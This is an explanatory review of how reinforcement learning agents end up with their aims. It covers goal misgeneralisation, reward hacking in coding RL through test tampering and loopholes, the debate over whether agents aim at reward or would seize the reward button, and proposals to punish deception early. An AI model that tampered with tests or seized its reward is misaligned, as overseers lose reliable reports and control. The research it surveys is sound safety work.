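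Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels by *regret*, the gap between the policy's return in a level and the best possible return there. A mouse that ignores misplaced cheese has high regret in exactly the levels where that is a mistake, so training repeats those levels. They proved that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return after any change in the mix of levels.

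In experiments, all the regret-based methods worked in the corner world when 1% of levels were separating levels. When the most flexible method was given the exact best return for each level, it worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex world.

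### When the best score is the wrong behaviour

In *reward hacking*, a model exploits a flaw in the reward to score well without doing what its designers intended. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem. The behaviour that scores highest is then the wrong one, and a better optimiser may only reach it sooner.

| Failure | Reward in training | Intended task in training | What could fix it |
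|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at a low return | Low | Done badly | Better optimisation or exploration |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High | Done well | Training situations that separate the goals |
| Reward hacking | High | Not done | A reward that matches the task |

Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation by measuring how the agent scores on the training reward in the new situation. A reward hacker still scores well, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly.

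Flawed rewards are common in coding data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from the training set of one coding model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. Training on these attempts teaches the wrong behaviour even if they were not deliberate exploits. Repairing the tests is also hard, since 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected the correct fix.

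In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when hacking takes over by running reinforcement learning 325 times on LeetCode programming problems, in a setup with two known loopholes. They used models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and tested 33 *recipes*, each a combination of starting model, problem order and training settings. They defined the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

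A model that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. For the same starting model, changing the problem order, the learning rate or the number of answers sampled per problem could shift the onset substantially. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and sampling more answers per problem made the onset earlier. More sampling helps a policy find rare answers with high rewards, whether or not the designer wants them.

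The onset also depended partly on chance. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and repeatedly split the runs into two groups of five. The median onset in one group differed from the median in the other by 24% on average. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, was off by only 11%. This is evidence that much of the process is predictable, though only for problems from the same pool and loopholes the researchers could already detect.

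*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) changed the reward instead. In its LeetCode experiments, a model could cheat by defining or altering the function that runs the tests, and a stricter checker examined every answer that passed. One formula used the strict verdict as the reward, so a caught hack earned no more than an honest failure. Hacks still made up between 1.37% and 21.09% of answers over steps 31 to 40, depending on the seed. The other formula doubled the strict verdict and subtracted the ordinary one, so a caught hack earned less than an honest failure. It removed these hacks in all three seeds.

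Under the first formula, hacking no longer increases reward, so the remaining hacks are a result of incomplete optimisation, like the stalled runs in earlier sections. They probably persist because a hack and an honest failure receive the same reward, so no update favours one over the other. Tampering also doesn't reduce the reward when the model's solution happens to be correct.

### What affects the outcome

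Whether an agent ends with a good or a poor return can depend on its starting policy, as in Ahmed and colleagues' gridworld, on early rewards, as in Tang and colleagues' Agar.io games, or on exploration, as in Chung and colleagues' bandit. The order of tasks can also affect which of two high-scoring behaviours appears. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to search for a safer problem order, and hacking became dominant 96.6% later on the same set of problems.

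Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training history shapes agents' aims. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of the agents in a second stage with another object. They tested the resulting 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs.

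The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, and correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the rest. After the second stage, agents still preferred features from the first. The second-stage mazes held only one object, so an agent could keep its old preference and still be optimal.

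Training on an early goal could also block learning about a later one. An agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross ended up more attracted to red, but much less attracted to crosses, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red already led it to the new goal, so it had little error left from which to learn about the shape. When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably.

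Across all the agents, however, preferences depended much less on the order of the training stages than on what the agents had trained on. Brown and Young extended the data to 298 agents, some of which had also seen unrewarded objects in training, and built a simple model that predicts preferences from training history. The model's average error was 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of the stages, 0.204 for one that used only the last stage, and 0.368 for random guessing.

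These agents usually followed shape more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it followed colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time. Both studies used image-processing networks and PPO. Both features fit the training reward equally well, so the agent's preference must depend on something else, such as the implicit bias of the network and optimiser, and it is hard to predict which feature the agent will follow.

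### How much depends on accidents

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger discussed this question in 2022. They called it *path dependence*, meaning how much the result of training depends on chance events during the run. Researchers could predict a system's aims from its architecture, data and reward if path dependence is low. If it is high, two runs with the same setup could produce systems with different aims, and researchers would have to follow each run as it happens.

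One argument is that supervised learning should have low path dependence and reinforcement learning should have high path dependence, because an agent's updates change the data it later trains on, so a small early difference can grow.

Results on returns broadly fit this argument. Tanaka and Mahmood found much wider variation between seeds in many reinforcement learning tasks than in their supervised ones. But supervised models can also differ from one another, since Yang and Park's transformers generalised very differently after fine-tuning despite nearly equal pretraining losses.

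The evidence on which goals agents learn is thinner and mixed. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned the same wrong goal from every seed, which suggests low path dependence. Deng and colleagues' repeated runs differed in when hacking took over, but runs can differ in timing and still end at the same behaviour. Brown and Young call their agents' values path dependent, and those values do depend on the tasks the researchers chose. But each agent had only one seed, so the study does not isolate the effect of chance.

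### Must a trained agent aim at reward?

Some arguments about AI risk assume that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward itself. Such an agent might take over the computer that issues the reward. Alex Turner argued against this assumption in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

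Turner's main point is that reward makes some actions more likely in some situations, or as he puts it, it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, which probably involve recognising and picking up rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but if training has never strengthened thoughts about the button, this knowledge gives it no motive to press it.

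Turner argues that training can select for high reward without selecting specifically for agents that seek it, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

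In his view, the convergence theorems for reinforcement learning don't support the objection, because they assume the agent keeps trying every action. An agent in the real world won't do that, and it may never try seizing the button. He also argues that an agent with some other goal would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would change that goal.

In later notes, Turner restricted the argument to policy gradient methods such as PPO that do not plan with a model of the world, and withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it. He also said that he had not yet analysed agents that start from a pretrained language model, which now matter most in practice.

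Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted in the comments on the essay that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, and that gradient descent generally misses the optimal policy. But he doubted that this supports Turner's argument, because gradient descent could miss the optimal policy and still find one that seeks reward. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they will lead to reward tends to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, and he expects gradient descent to move towards whatever earns more.

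He also questioned whether exploration is the obstacle. Unless the reward is close to perfect, the actions that complete the task already differ from those that earn the reward in ordinary training, so the agent can benefit from attending to reward without discovering a distant button. Language models also learned to use the meanings of words, though they didn't at first, which shows that gradient descent can build kinds of reasoning that were absent at the start.

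Turner answered that the comparison with language models is weak, because supervised learning supplies an exact gradient towards the right output. In his example, an agent has learned to collect raspberries worth 1 each, while a blueberry worth 100 lies inside a maze. If the agent never enters the maze, it never receives the update that would make it seek blueberries. It might stay out on purpose to preserve its preference for raspberries. Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee that update could also foresee the larger reward, and that existing planning algorithms would seek the blueberry.

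The blueberry is the same kind of trap as AA in the two-move example, so Turner is right that there can be a better policy that no practical training run would find. Christiano's point about imperfect rewards matters because the agent may not need to solve a maze to find higher reward. If the reward and the task already differ in situations the agent often visits, it will sample behaviour that exploits the difference.

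The experiments support part of each position. The CoinRun agent earned the full training reward without aiming at the coin, and it walked away from the states its critic valued most, which fits Turner's account. But that agent was a small network with no understanding of its own training, so its behavior doesn't test Christiano's claim about systems that do understand their training. The LeetCode runs confirm that training can reinforce the use of a loophole until it becomes the dominant behavior, but they don't show that the models aimed at reward, because a habit of tampering with tests would produce the same answers.

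### Large basins

Another argument is based on basin size. Among policies with a high return, gradient descent tends to find those with large basins, so it should rarely find a policy whose slightly less skilful versions earn very little. One proposal based on this is to punish deception early and heavily, while a model is still bad at it and overseers can catch it. The proposal, which its proposer called speculative, assumes that honest behaviour remains honest as a model becomes more capable.

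The stag hunt supports the part of the argument about risky policies, since a heavy penalty for hunting alone left the best strategy with a tiny basin of attraction. However, where training starts depends on how developers initialise the network or on its pretraining, so a basin that is large overall may contain few of the actual starting points.

A large basin also doesn't show that a policy has the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues' agents consistently learned to "go right" because it was easy to find, but it was the wrong goal. There is also no measurement showing that deceptive policies have small basins. Brown and Young's finding that early preferences persist gives the proposal weak support, though preferences for coloured shapes are very different from honesty.

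### From similar losses to an agent's aims

When supervised training runs reach similar losses, we can expect another run of the same kind to do about as well on similar data. We would have to test the trained models in situations where different goals lead to different behaviour before concluding that they learned the same goal. Even if they behave the same way in those tests, they may all have learned the same wrong goal.

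Good local minima in supervised learning do not imply that a reinforcement learning agent will find the policy with the highest reward, including any policy that seizes control of the reward. That inference also requires that the agent try the relevant behaviour often enough for training to strengthen it. Agents do get stuck at poor policies, but a developer cannot rely on this to stop an agent from finding a loophole, because larger samples or a different order of problems can make hacking appear earlier.

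A model that learns to hack one reward may not have bad aims in general. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites work in which hacking learned in production coding environments led to broader misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. Neither this model nor one trained without hacking gave misaligned answers on their main test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in the hacking model.
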